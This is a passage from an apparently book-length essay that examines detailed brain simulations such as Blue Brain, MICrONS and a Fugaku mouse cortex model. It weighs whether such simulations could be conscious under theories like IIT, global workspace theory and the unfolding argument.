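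The team counted cells in stained tissue to work out how many neurons the block needed, and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre. The block's volume is 0.29 cubic millimetres, so it contains about 31,500 neurons, 87 per cent of them excitatory. The program placed each neuron at a random position within its layer and chose a shape whose branches would reach the right depths.

The program then connected the neurons. A neuron sends spikes along its axon and receives signals on its dendrites, so a synapse can form wherever one neuron's axon comes close to another's dendrite. The program found about 638 million such places. If each were a synapse, almost every neuron would connect to all its neighbours, which does not happen in real cortex. The program therefore removed some contacts at random. It then removed connections with very few contacts, because real cortical neurons usually connect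 through several synapses. Finally, it removed whole connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. This left about 37 million synapses, or 6 per cent of the possible ones.

The model represents this kind of tissue statistically. The team built 42 versions of the block, using measurements from five animals and their average, and no version copies the wiring of any actual rat. This poses a small puzzle for functionalists, because Kanai and Ma's theorem compares a machine with a particular system, whereas this model represents a type of tissue, and its closest match would be a piece of cortex that no rat has ever had.

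To give each neuron electrical properties, the team distributed up to 13 kinds of ion channel over its surface, and a program adjusted their densities until the simulated spikes resembled recorded ones in height, width and timing. The team then tested the model neurons with stimuli not used in the fitting and kept about 40 per cent of the neurons. For most of the 1,941 types of connection, nobody had measured the strength of the synapses, so the team used averages from similar connections. Even where measurements existed, the simulated responses were too weak. The team concluded that the published values were two to three times too low and raised them until single connections matched experiments.

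Running the block took a supercomputer. In 2015 the project used Blue Brain IV, which included four cabinets of IBM's Blue Gene/Q and ranked 100th in the world. Four such cabinets contain 65,536 processor cores, about two for every neuron in the block, and draw about 330 kilowatts at full load. Later experiments ran on a newer machine, BlueBrain5, according to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has four times as many neurons but runs on an ordinary computer. To keep all the processors busy, the Blue Brain software could split one neuron into pieces and assign them to different processors. If a machine must have one lasting physical part for each neuron, such parts would be harder to find here than in the Loihi 2 chips.

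### What the simulated tissue reproduced

The team first tried to reproduce what living slices of cortex do in a dish. They joined seven blocks into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons and made the neurons more excitable. Bursts of activity swept through the slice about once a second, as they do in real slices.

But real slices usually sit in a bath with about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain, and calcium makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter. When the team lowered the simulated calcium from 2 to 1 millimolar, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then tested this in 12 living slices, adding potassium to excite the neurons. With high calcium, nine slices burst regularly, about once a second. With low calcium, only two burst, and sparsely. In the model, lowering calcium stops the bursts because it weakens excitation much more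 than inhibition.

The simulated tissue also responded differently in the two conditions to input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. With high calcium, activating four or more thalamic fibres set off the same large wave across the whole tissue. At a calcium level closer to that of a living brain, the response stayed local and grew with the number of fibres activated.

To compare the model with living animals, the team imitated the movement of one whisker by activating 60 thalamic fibres at once. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons tended to fire first, as in recordings from anaesthetised adult rats, but fewer neurons reduced their firing in the simulation than in the rats. In another test, some neurons fired along with the rest of the population while others fired largely independently of it, which also matched recordings from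 living animals.

Markram and colleagues write that they reproduced these findings without tuning parameters. This is true in that they did not refit the model for each experiment, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they had already fitted its parts to data, and for all the comparisons with living animals they ran the model near the transition between synchronous bursts and irregular firing. Some effects depend on being near this transition. For example, a precise pattern of three spikes appeared there but not at 1 millimolar calcium. The team therefore predicts that living cortex operates near the transition, which is plausible but needs support from experiments outside the model.

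The model also does not switch between active and silent states as living cortex does. The team thinks this switching may need the thalamus, other cortical areas or neuromodulators. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuromodulation, blood vessels and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons and affect their signals. Its synapses change strength over fractions of a second, but the model does not learn.

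### The dispute over wiring and over promises

Before the 2015 model appeared, Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who later helped lead the FlyWire project, criticized Blue Brain in a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He credited Markram with realistic model neurons, but wrote that without a connectome of the cortex, the project had to rely on Peters' rule, the assumption that neurons connect with some fixed probability wherever their branches meet. He expected researchers to find many exceptions to this rule, and if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too, however good its neurons were.

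Seung thought this problem was worse for the cortex than for the worm. The worm's 300 or so neurons belong to about 100 types, so almost every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. A mammal's cortex has far fewer neuron types than neurons, so most of the information about an individual must lie in the connections. On this view, Blue Brain had models of the neurons but lacked the wiring, the reverse of the worm modellers' position.

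Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2015 model, because its removal steps go beyond Peters' rule. Electron microscopy of a small piece of mouse cortex had shown more multi-synapse connections than a simple form of the rule predicts. When Markram and colleagues applied the same analysis to their model, they found a similar excess. But many different wiring diagrams could share these statistics, so the match does not show that the model connects the right neurons to each other.

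Seung's other complaint was that the project had no clear criterion for success. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, makes a related argument about the 2015 results. He acknowledges that the model's activity resembles some activity in a living brain, but he denies that this validates the model, because much simpler models also show sparse firing and travelling waves. Such activity therefore cannot show that the model's extra detail is right. One of his examples of a simpler model is Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman's model of the whole cortex. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes it as having 22 basic types of neuron with simplified dendrites, and reports that it sustains its own activity and produces several of the rhythms found in human brains.

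Frégnac also cites a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who found the model's fine structure probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions, which depend on simple formulas for how synapses release neurotransmitter. Koch and Buice proposed an imitation game in which an expert sees recordings and has to say which came from the simulation. Frégnac thinks spikes alone would make this test too easy to pass, since different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. A silent neuron may be at rest, or strong inhibition may be cancelling its input. A test that included interventions would expose more of these differences.

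The promises around the project caused at least as much anger as the model. In 2009 Markram said in a public lecture that he would build a digital human brain within ten years. Frégnac argues that such promises helped win funding for Blue Brain and for the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that Markram launched. He argues that the goals then shifted from understanding the mind to building databases and computing tools. He also says that treating the model's activity as equivalent to conscious brain activity goes "one bridge too far". The 2015 paper does not claim that the simulated tissue is conscious.

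In a 2011 interview that Frégnac quotes, Markram replied that the project was building "a facility to build brain models". Scientists would book time on it to test a hypothesis, as they do on a telescope, and the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. This reply does not justify the promise of 2009, but it sets a reasonable standard for the work, and the 2015 paper contains an example that meets it. Published counts of neurons were too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue, so the team counted again and found that the older figures were indeed too low. They caught the error because the numbers had to fit together in one model, which is useful even if Frégnac is right about everything else.

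### Larger models after the project's end

The project extended the model before closing in December 2024. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* used seven connected blocks to imitate the images researchers get by staining living cortex with a dye that responds to voltage. Two papers from January 2026 describe a much larger model of the touch areas of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons in eight neighbouring regions and more than 13 billion synapses.

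In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the wiring can be predicted from the positions of the neurons' branches. The method worked for one major class of inhibitory neuron but not for two others, which connect to their targets more selectively. This supports Seung's suspicion for part of the circuit. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) simulated the model's activity and tried a version rewired according to rules found with electron microscopy. The larger model includes longer connections, and stimulating one region could affect activity in others.

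The project originally shared the 2015 model through its own web portal, which ModelDB, a public archive of neuroscience models, lists as *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that grew out of the project, now offers Blue Brain's models and software to other researchers. A part of the larger model with about 212,000 neurons has also been released.

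### Measured wiring and a simulated mouse cortex

In April 2025 the MICrONS programme, an American collaboration that included Seung's laboratory, published measurements of both activity and wiring from the same piece of cortex, which Blue Brain had lacked. The researchers showed films to an awake mouse while a microscope recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thin sections, imaged them with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Researchers can therefore look up both what many of the neurons responded to and where their connections go.

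Neurons that respond to similar features of a scene are more likely to connect than the closeness of their branches would predict. Blue Brain's wiring algorithm cannot reproduce this pattern because it has no information about what any neuron responds to. If experience depends on how neurons with particular roles affect one another, the model may have the right density of connections but lack the organization needed for experience.

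MICrONS also found roughly four times as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the Blue Brain model contains. Differences in species and age may explain some of this gap, but much of it arises because the model includes almost no synapses from neurons outside the block. In a living brain, axons from elsewhere form a large share of the synapses in any small piece of cortex. Markram and colleagues partly compensated for the missing signals with noise, by increasing the rate at which excitatory synapses release neurotransmitter at random.

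The MICrONS map is incomplete and is not yet a model. Software traced most of its neurons, but people have corrected only a fraction of these tracings, and many axons leave the volume. Like FlyWire's map, it has no values for ion channels.

A simulation announced in November 2025 has the opposite strengths. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their model has about 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and each second of activity took roughly half a minute to simulate. The wiring is again a prediction, based on databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The run showed that a simulation of this size is possible, but it did not test whether the simulated cortex can do what a mouse's cortex does.

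| Project | Tissue | Size | Source of the wiring | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2015 | Block of rat touch cortex | About 31,000 neurons, 37 million synapses | Predicted from neuron shapes | Simulated |
| Larger Blue Brain model, 2026 | Eight regions of rat touch cortex | 4.2 million neurons, over 13 billion synapses | Predicted, with longer connections | Simulated |
| MICrONS, 2025 | About 1 cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | Over 200,000 cells, 500 million synapses | Electron microscopy, partly corrected | Recorded in a living mouse |
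| Fugaku, 2025 | Whole mouse cortex | About 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Predicted from cell types and regional connections | Simulated |

The obvious next step is to combine them in a model of the whole cortex that uses measured wiring for its local circuits. That model would still lack the thalamus and the rest of the brain.

### Islands of awareness

As with the worm and the fly, a functionalist must first ask whether the living tissue could be conscious. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini discuss this kind of question in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), which defines an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by input from the world or the body and that its subject cannot express through movement.

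Dreamers have vivid experiences while their brains largely ignore the senses and block most movement, so neither present input nor present behaviour seems necessary for consciousness. Bayne and colleagues consider three cases in which brain tissue is more isolated than a dreamer's brain. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting a large part of one hemisphere but leaving it in the skull with its blood supply. Researchers at Yale have restored some cellular functions in the brains of slaughtered pigs, though not the coordinated electrical activity that consciousness would presumably need. Laboratories also grow small clumps of human brain tissue, called organoids, from stem cells. Bayne and colleagues do not claim that any of these is conscious, and they suggest looking for evidence in the tissue's own activity, for example with the perturbational complexity index.

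One objection comes from theories on which experience consists in an animal's active engagement with its surroundings, so an isolated brain experiences nothing. Defenders of these theories can answer the apparent counterexample of dreams by replying that every dreamer has spent years awake in a body. A disconnected hemisphere also has such a past, but an organoid does not, and neither does the Blue Brain model, whose wiring was not shaped by any rat's experience.

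Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues later examined the strongest of the three cases in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025), which reports recordings from ten children before and after surgery. While the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and still did months or years later. This counts against rich experience in the isolated tissue but does not rule it out, since people sometimes report dreams after waking from sleep with slow waves.

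The Blue Brain block is far smaller than a hemisphere, but with high calcium its spontaneous activity is also slow and synchronous. Its response to input is widespread but much the same each time when calcium is high, and graded but local when calcium is low. Neither response is both widespread and varied, so neither seems likely to score high on the perturbational complexity index, though Markram and colleagues did not calculate it.

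In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (2018), Mattia D'Andola, Massimini and colleagues applied a version of the index to living slices of ferret cortex. They stimulated the slices and found low complexity during slow waves and higher complexity when drugs made the activity more like that of a waking brain. So the index can rise in tissue that few people would call awake. Either such slices have a trace of experience, or the index measures something that waking brains need but that is not sufficient for consciousness.

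### Three theories applied to the block

While the living block of tissue is part of a rat's brain, it presumably belongs to a larger complex. Under integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, it then has no experience of its own. If somebody cuts the block out and keeps it alive, it no longer belongs to that complex, but its neurons still affect each other through dense loops. Removing its connections to the rest of the brain could therefore turn the block, or some part of it, into a new complex, and so a new subject with its own small experience.

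How much experience this would be depends on the tissue's state. Silent neurons count in IIT, but Tononi and his colleagues think that consciousness fades in deep sleep because neurons fall silent soon after any activity, whatever caused it. Different causes then no longer have different effects. A slice that bursts once a second may have the same problem, and changing the calcium in its bath could then change its phi. None of this applies to the supercomputer, where "calcium" is a number in memory and where Tononi and Koch expect only tiny complexes.

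Under global workspace theory, the block has nothing to broadcast to. In the theory's neural version, the long-range connections come from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The model includes these neurons but only the local parts of their axons. Memory, planning and speech are outside the block, and a living block cut out of the cortex would lack them too. At most, the block corresponds to one of the specialized processes that compete for access to a workspace.

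The sudden wave that four thalamic fibres trigger in high calcium resembles ignition in being all or nothing and spreading everywhere. But ignition in the theory makes particular information available to other processes, while the simulated wave is much the same whichever stimulus triggers it. Activity also spreads widely in some epileptic seizures, and people usually lose consciousness during them. The larger rat model and the Fugaku simulation are better places to look for a workspace, since they contain several regions that could send and receive information. A modeller would have to show that one region's activity carries information that the others use.

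Of the three theories, recurrent processing theory most readily allows that a fragment of cortex could be conscious, because it does not require a broadcast. The Blue Brain block has many loops within and between its layers, and its response to a simulated whisker movement passes through them. If any local loops were enough for consciousness, a machine that realized this circuit could experience touch, and so could a living brain slice when an experimenter stimulates its thalamic fibres.

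Lamme's evidence, however, concerns feedback between stages of perception, such as signals from higher visual areas that help early ones separate a figure from its background. A block that represents part of a single area has no later stage to send such signals back. Without input from the thalamus, its loops also have no stimulus to process. They may produce spontaneous activity, as loops in a dreaming brain do, but a dreaming brain has higher areas and memories that can supply content for that activity. Defenders of the theory can therefore deny experience to the block without denying it to a larger piece of cortex, if they can say how many stages are enough.

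### Dendritic integration theory and the shape of neurons

Unlike these theories, dendritic integration theory gives a special role to the Blue Brain model's most distinctive feature, its branching neurons. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum set it out in *Cellular Mechanisms of Conscious Processing* (2020). The theory concerns the large pyramidal neurons of layer 5, deep in the cortex. Each has short dendrites around its cell body and a long one, the apical dendrite, that reaches almost to the surface.

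Sensory input mostly arrives near the neuron's cell body, while feedback from higher areas mostly reaches the top of the apical dendrite. Feedback alone has little effect on the cell body because it weakens on its way down the dendrite. But if the cell body fires at about the same moment, its spike travels back up the dendrite and, together with the feedback, opens calcium channels there. The resulting calcium spike makes the neuron fire a rapid burst. A single cell can thus signal that sensory evidence agrees with predictions from the rest of the brain.

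Aru and colleagues propose that conscious processing depends on this coupling between the two ends. They rely partly on an experiment in which Suzuki and Larkum used light to stimulate the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in mice. The stimulation increased firing at the cell body in awake mice but had much less effect there under anaesthesia, although the dendrites still responded. In other experiments, researchers in Larkum's laboratory trained mice to report a small whisker movement. The mice were more likely to report it when calcium activity in the apical dendrites was strong, and suppressing that activity made them miss weak movements.

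These findings make the mechanism a good candidate for a role in perception, but they do not show that experience requires it. Anaesthetics change much else in the brain, and a mouse that fails to report a touch may have felt it weakly or not detected it at all. Insects and worms have no layer 5 pyramidal neurons, so if the mechanism is necessary, living flies are unconscious and even a perfect model of one would be too. If some other circuit can do the same job, the shape of the neuron matters only because of what it allows the neuron to compute.

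A point neuron cannot reproduce the mechanism, because it has no separate ends to couple. The Blue Brain model has the anatomy the theory requires but lacks most of the process. Its pyramidal neurons have apical dendrites with their own ion channels, and the team fitted them to data on how spikes travel back up the dendrite. But Markram and colleagues found no significant bursting in the excitatory neurons of two-week-old rats, so they gave all the model's excitatory neurons a steady firing pattern. The model also lacks the feedback fibres from higher areas that would excite the tops of the dendrites, and the neuromodulators that help to couple the two ends in a waking animal.

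A functionalist who accepts the theory does not need a model to include every branch. Two linked compartments, one for each end of the cell, might be enough to make the neuron burst when both kinds of input arrive together, and simulating two takes much less computation than simulating hundreds. To test this, a modeller could give an adult version of the block realistic feedback, remove only the calcium channels in the apical dendrites, and compare its responses with those of a network of two-compartment neurons treated in the same way. If the responses matched, the rest of the branching would be unnecessary under this theory.

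## What these simulations could and could not reveal about consciousness

If a network of two-compartment neurons responded to every test as the Blue Brain block does, modellers would know that the extra branches in the Blue Brain neurons don't affect those responses. They would still not know whether the computer running either simulation had any experience. The fly model shows why, because engineers have already run it on two very different machines.

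### The same spikes on different machines

The Loihi 2 chips and an ordinary computer had matching average firing rates when they ran the same adapted version of the fly model. Suppose the engineers also gave both machines the same random inputs and rounding rules, so that their saved records showed every simulated neuron spiking at exactly the same moments.

Under IIT, the ordinary computer probably consists of many tiny complexes. Nobody has calculated phi for the chips, but if their circuits formed one large complex, IIT would imply that the chips had substantial experience and the computer had almost none. Nobody could discover this difference from the lists. An engineer with a workable method could trace the circuits of both machines and calculate phi for each, but would need some other sign of experience to show that a difference in phi meant a difference in experience. The usual signs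 are speech and behaviour, and the fly model does the same things on both machines.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) describes an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after every eighth coin, a case small enough to check by hand. The tollbooth's circuit needs eight internal states, which three binary digits can represent. The designer can choose which pattern of digits stands for which number of coins. Hanson and Walker chose the patterns for one circuit at random. For another, they chose patterns that let information flow in only one direction among the digits, as ordinary binary counting does.

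| Coins received | Random patterns | Binary counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or 8) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 011 |
| 4 | 111 | 100 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 110 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

In binary counting, the right-hand digit flips with every coin, the middle digit flips if the right-hand one is 1, and the left-hand digit flips if both of the others are 1. No digit affects a digit to its right, so phi is zero. With the random patterns, each digit's next value depends on both of the others. The left-hand digit, for instance, stays at 1 after 101 but changes to 0 after 111 or 100. Hanson and Walker report that this circuit has phi above zero in every state.

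A driver paying the toll can't tell which circuit is inside, but a technician could by flipping the left-hand digit. This never changes the other two digits if the circuit counts in binary, but it does if the circuit uses the random patterns. The dispute is about whether such an internal difference could be evidence of a difference in experience.

Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's supporters of using inconsistent standards to judge whether a system has experiences. In the laboratory, supporters infer experience from what people say and do, and by that standard the tollbooths are equivalent. But they rely on internal differences when they claim that a machine could behave like a person without experiencing anything. Hanson and Walker consider IIT already falsified if behaviour is the standard, because it makes different predictions for systems that behave alike. They consider it unfalsifiable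 if the standard is internal states, because IIT derives its predictions from those same states.

### The unfolding argument

The tollbooth is a small instance of the unfolding argument, which Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) set out in *The Unfolding Argument*. It has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports.
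2. For every recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

Mathematical theorems support the second premise by showing that recurrent and feedforward networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, though the feedforward version often needs many more neurons. The premise also covers experiments that stimulate the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses, because Doerig and colleagues count the stimulation as part of the input.

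Doerig and colleagues argue from these premises that IIT is either false or outside science. Suppose a recurrent network reports seeing a picture, and a feedforward network gives the same reports in every experiment. According to IIT, only the recurrent one can be conscious. If IIT's supporters concede that the feedforward network is conscious too, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can support them, and the only reason to believe the denial is IIT itself. Doerig and colleagues say the same of recurrent processing theory, which also makes consciousness depend on how signals travel.

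Conversely, Doerig and colleagues describe how to give a feedforward network as much phi as one likes without changing what it does. The designer inserts a component with very high phi, such as a large grid of logic gates, then adds a feedforward stage that undoes its effect on the signal. With a different component, the designer could build a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, experiences the smell of ham.

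In one of their examples, surgeons replace the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person still talks about the sound of rain in the same way. Under a theory that ties hearing to recurrent wiring, the person may now hear nothing, and the surgeons could not find this out by asking.

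The unfolding argument needs only two systems that have the same function but different causal structures, so it can apply to a computer running a brain model, which is usually not an unfolded network. The 117-unit computer of Findlay and colleagues and the small network it simulates are such a pair, so the argument applies directly to IIT's claim that simulations experience almost nothing. It doesn't show that simulations experience more, because someone who claimed that the computer was conscious would have no decisive experiment to support that claim either.

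### How IIT's defenders reply

The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes a published defence of IIT. The defenders object that the unfolding argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist view. They accept that two systems with the same input-output function are alike in many respects, "except for consciousness". They also think it fair to consider what is known about the inside of a human when comparing a person with a machine whose workings are hidden.

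This reply is strongest against the fourth premise, because researchers can come to trust a brain measure even if they start without one. They first established that the perturbational complexity index correlates with consciousness in people who can speak, and doctors now use it on patients who cannot. Brain activity then counts as evidence even when it conflicts with behaviour. But this works because the patients' brains closely resemble those on which researchers calibrated the index. Nobody has calibrated it on feedforward brains or computers. The reply therefore helps to protect IIT as a theory of human brains, but IIT's claims about machines remain untested.

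Doerig and colleagues can also explain why phi might track consciousness in people without being identical to it. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and recurrent circuits do more with fewer neurons. Waking brains may therefore have high phi because they process a lot of information efficiently. The tollbooth circuits both use three digits, which weakens the possible reply that recurrent and feedforward systems differ measurably in efficiency.

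In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), Herzog, Schurger and Doerig also argue that if phi can change without any change in what a system does, then experience as IIT defines it has no effect on reports, or is "epiphenomenal". Yet IIT's axioms come from what people say their experience is like. Herzog and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the theory has reason to distrust the reports it is based on.

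A supporter of IIT can answer that the axioms rest on each person's direct acquaintance with experience, and that phi and reports are correlated in human brains even if one could occur without the other elsewhere. This answer may satisfy a reader who checks the axioms against their own experience. It does less to explain why people write down the right axioms, since an accurate simulation of Tononi's brain would write the same ones. Murray Shanahan's thought experiment about Tononi's twin raises the same difficulty.

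### Prediction, inference and substitution

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects most theories of consciousness, not only IIT. They describe a test as a comparison between two results that come from the same set of data, o. The theory gives a set of predicted experiences, pred(o), usually on the basis of brain measurements. The experimenter separately infers an experience, inf(o), usually from a report. The two conflict if

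inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. Either the theory or the inference is then wrong.

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The experience inferred from the report stays the same, so at least one of the two predictions must conflict with it. Kleiner and Hoel call internal data and reports independent if either system's internals can be changed freely while the report stays fixed. They prove that if the two are independent and the theory does not make the same prediction for everything, a substitution exists for every possible report. It follows that either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong.

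Kleiner and Hoel's examples include artificial neural networks, whose designers can add or rewire hidden units without affecting the output, and a Turing machine that produces the same conversation as a person. A theorist can avoid this problem by defining consciousness in terms of the reports themselves, as behaviourists do. But then prediction and inference always agree, and no experiment could refute the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think this is arguably true of global workspace theory too.

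Researchers disagree about whether functionalism escapes the unfolding argument. Doerig and colleagues think it does, because a workspace can broadcast through a feedforward network. In their toy version, each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any step. They add that the argument would still apply to a workspace theory that requires recurrence itself. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) claims to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no substitutions. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories, including higher-order thought theory, are vulnerable as well. It replaces a program with a standard network that computes the same function, and counts a theory as falsified if its verdict on the network differs from its verdict on the program.

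Functionalists who think only a system's input-output function matters must reach the same verdict about consciousness in a recurrent machine and an unfolded substitute with the same function. Kanai and Ma, however, distinguish the two machines by intervening on their parts. Their version of functionalism therefore predicts differences in consciousness that no report could confirm, a problem it shares with IIT.

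The theorem also depends on which systems one considers. In a living human brain, internal activity and reports are not independent in Kleiner and Hoel's sense, because the activity produces the reports and nobody can freely change the activity while preserving the reports. An experimenter who studies only people might never find a substitution, and a theory could pass every test on them. Extending the theory to all physical systems creates a problem, because computers that run accurate brain simulations would be the substitutes that Kleiner and Hoel describe.

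### What a report from a simulation would be worth

Suppose that a future simulation of a human brain tells its operators that it is seeing a vivid red. If the simulation is accurate, it says this because the person it copies would have said it in the same circumstances. How much should the operators' opinion change? By the usual rule for weighing evidence,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious).

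For a perfectly accurate copy, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how eloquent the report is or how long the operators question the simulation.

A functionalist may object that an accurate copy could not give the report without having the experience. The machine would then be conscious, but that conclusion follows from functionalism and the accuracy of the copy, and the report adds nothing once both are granted. A supporter of IIT expects an unconscious computer to give the same report.

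The report could still be good evidence that the simulation is accurate. If modellers built the simulation only from wiring and physiology, without fitting it to anyone's speech, and it began to describe visual illusions as people do, they would have strong reason to think they had captured the organization behind such descriptions. If the simulation instead denied having any experience, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the model, since the person it copies would not have denied it.

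Even in people, reports and behaviour can mislead. Tononi and Koch mention sleepwalkers, who may speak although it is doubtful that they experience anything, and dreamers, who lie still while having vivid experiences. Researchers can wake a dreamer and ask. They can also study experience without needing a report in every trial. In one method described by Kleiner and Hoel, researchers first establish which involuntary eye movements accompany people's reports of a changing image, then record only the eye movements.

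No such calibration is possible for a fly. Kleiner and Hoel allow an animal's behaviour to stand in for a report, but nobody has established which of a fly's movements accompany experience, if any do. When the fly model extends its proboscis, it can at best match the living fly, whose own movement is uncertain evidence of experience.

### Experiments that only a simulation allows

Simulations can do more to show which parts of a nervous system a behaviour needs. Experiments of this kind shuffled the fly model's weights, made its glutamate excitatory and lowered the calcium in the Blue Brain slice. They studied feeding and bursting, but modellers could use the same methods on the loops and broadcasts that matter to theories of consciousness.

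A modeller can also return the whole network to exactly the same state, repeat the same random inputs and change one thing, so any difference between the runs must come from that change. No animal experiment allows this. A living fly's brain, for example, will always have changed slightly by the start of a second trial.

If a modeller removed the feedback onto the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and the network no longer distinguished weak sugar from strong, that would be a prediction about living flies, which experimenters could test. If recurrent processing theory is true of flies, it might also be a prediction about what they can consciously taste. Someone who combines that theory with computational functionalism could say that the computer running the simulation loses an experience too, provided it had one before. IIT gives no reason to think so, because the deletion changes some numbers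 in memory but leaves the processor's circuits as they were. The experiment is the same in both cases, so any conclusion about the computer's experience has to come from the theory.

Simulations could also help compare the measures that researchers use in place of phi. Barrett and colleagues report that several of these measures behave very differently even on simple model systems, with some rising and others falling when a parameter changes. Antonopoulos and colleagues used only one measure when they found a positive value in their six-node worm model, so their conclusion may depend on that choice. Calculating several measures on a fuller model of the worm would show whether it does.

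A simulated network is well suited to comparing these measures because the modeller knows every connection, can record every unit and can set units to chosen states instead of waiting for those states to occur. But agreement among the measures would not prove that they track phi, which is impractical to calculate for a network of this size. The measures would also describe the simulated network, not the processor running it.

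### Perturbational complexity in a model

The perturbational complexity index is an obvious measure to try. According to Barrett and colleagues, the response to a magnetic pulse in unconscious people stays near the stimulated spot and looks much the same across scalp electrodes.

To turn the response into a number, the analyst makes a grid with a row for each location in the cortex and a column for each moment after the pulse. An entry is 1 if activity there clearly differs from its level before the pulse, and 0 if it does not. A compression algorithm then scans the grid and counts the distinct patterns, c, that it needs to describe it. The index is

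(c × log₂ L) / (L × H),

where L is the number of entries and H measures how evenly they divide into ones and zeros, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if half are ones. If every row repeats the same simple sequence, the algorithm needs few patterns and the score is low. A large grid of random ones and zeros would score about 1.

A modeller could run the simulated network twice from the same state, with and without the pulse, and see the pulse's exact effect on every neuron. The modeller could also calculate the blurred signal that scalp electrodes would pick up and check whether it gives a similar score. To imitate an anaesthetic, the modeller could prolong the effect of inhibitory synapses, as many real anaesthetics do, and see whether the index falls. Testing the drug's other effects one at a time would show which are enough to lower the index.

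The evidence so far comes from work on slices of ferret cortex and from research, cited by Barrett and colleagues, that relates the index to an earlier version of phi in small systems of logic gates. The fly model has no resting activity, so the effect of a brief pulse would probably soon die out. Unless the model were changed, a low score would be weak evidence about waking flies.

Suppose, though, that an improved cortical model scores high until the modeller adds the simulated anaesthetic, and low afterwards. This would support an explanation of how the drug works in living brains. The computer's transistors would still switch just as they did before. Concluding that the computer has lost consciousness requires assuming that it was conscious and that its experience depended on the simulated activity rather than the hardware. Patients' scores can't justify these assumptions, because those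 scores all come from living brains.

### Testing a theory on people and applying it to machines

Tononi and Koch want to validate a theory in people before extending it to machines. They do not think brain signatures alone are enough to do this. One candidate signature, the P300 wave, is an electrical response to unexpected stimuli. It is absent in many minimally conscious patients and in some people with brain damage who can communicate. Tononi and Koch write that signatures found in healthy adults may or may not apply to infants or very different animals, and "certainly not to machines". They want a theory that explains why a signature accompanies experience, so that researchers can tell where else to expect experience.

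How well IIT has done in tests on people therefore matters. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) tested it directly against the neural version of global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi, Koch and Stanislas Dehaene, and researchers committed to neither agreed on the predictions, methods and criteria for failure in advance. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

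The experiment included 256 people. Of these, 120 had brain scans that track blood flow, 102 had recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and responded to occasional targets. Every image was easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

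| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both areas; orientation clearly only at the back; adding prefrontal data did not help |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; prefrontal activity at the start but not at the end |
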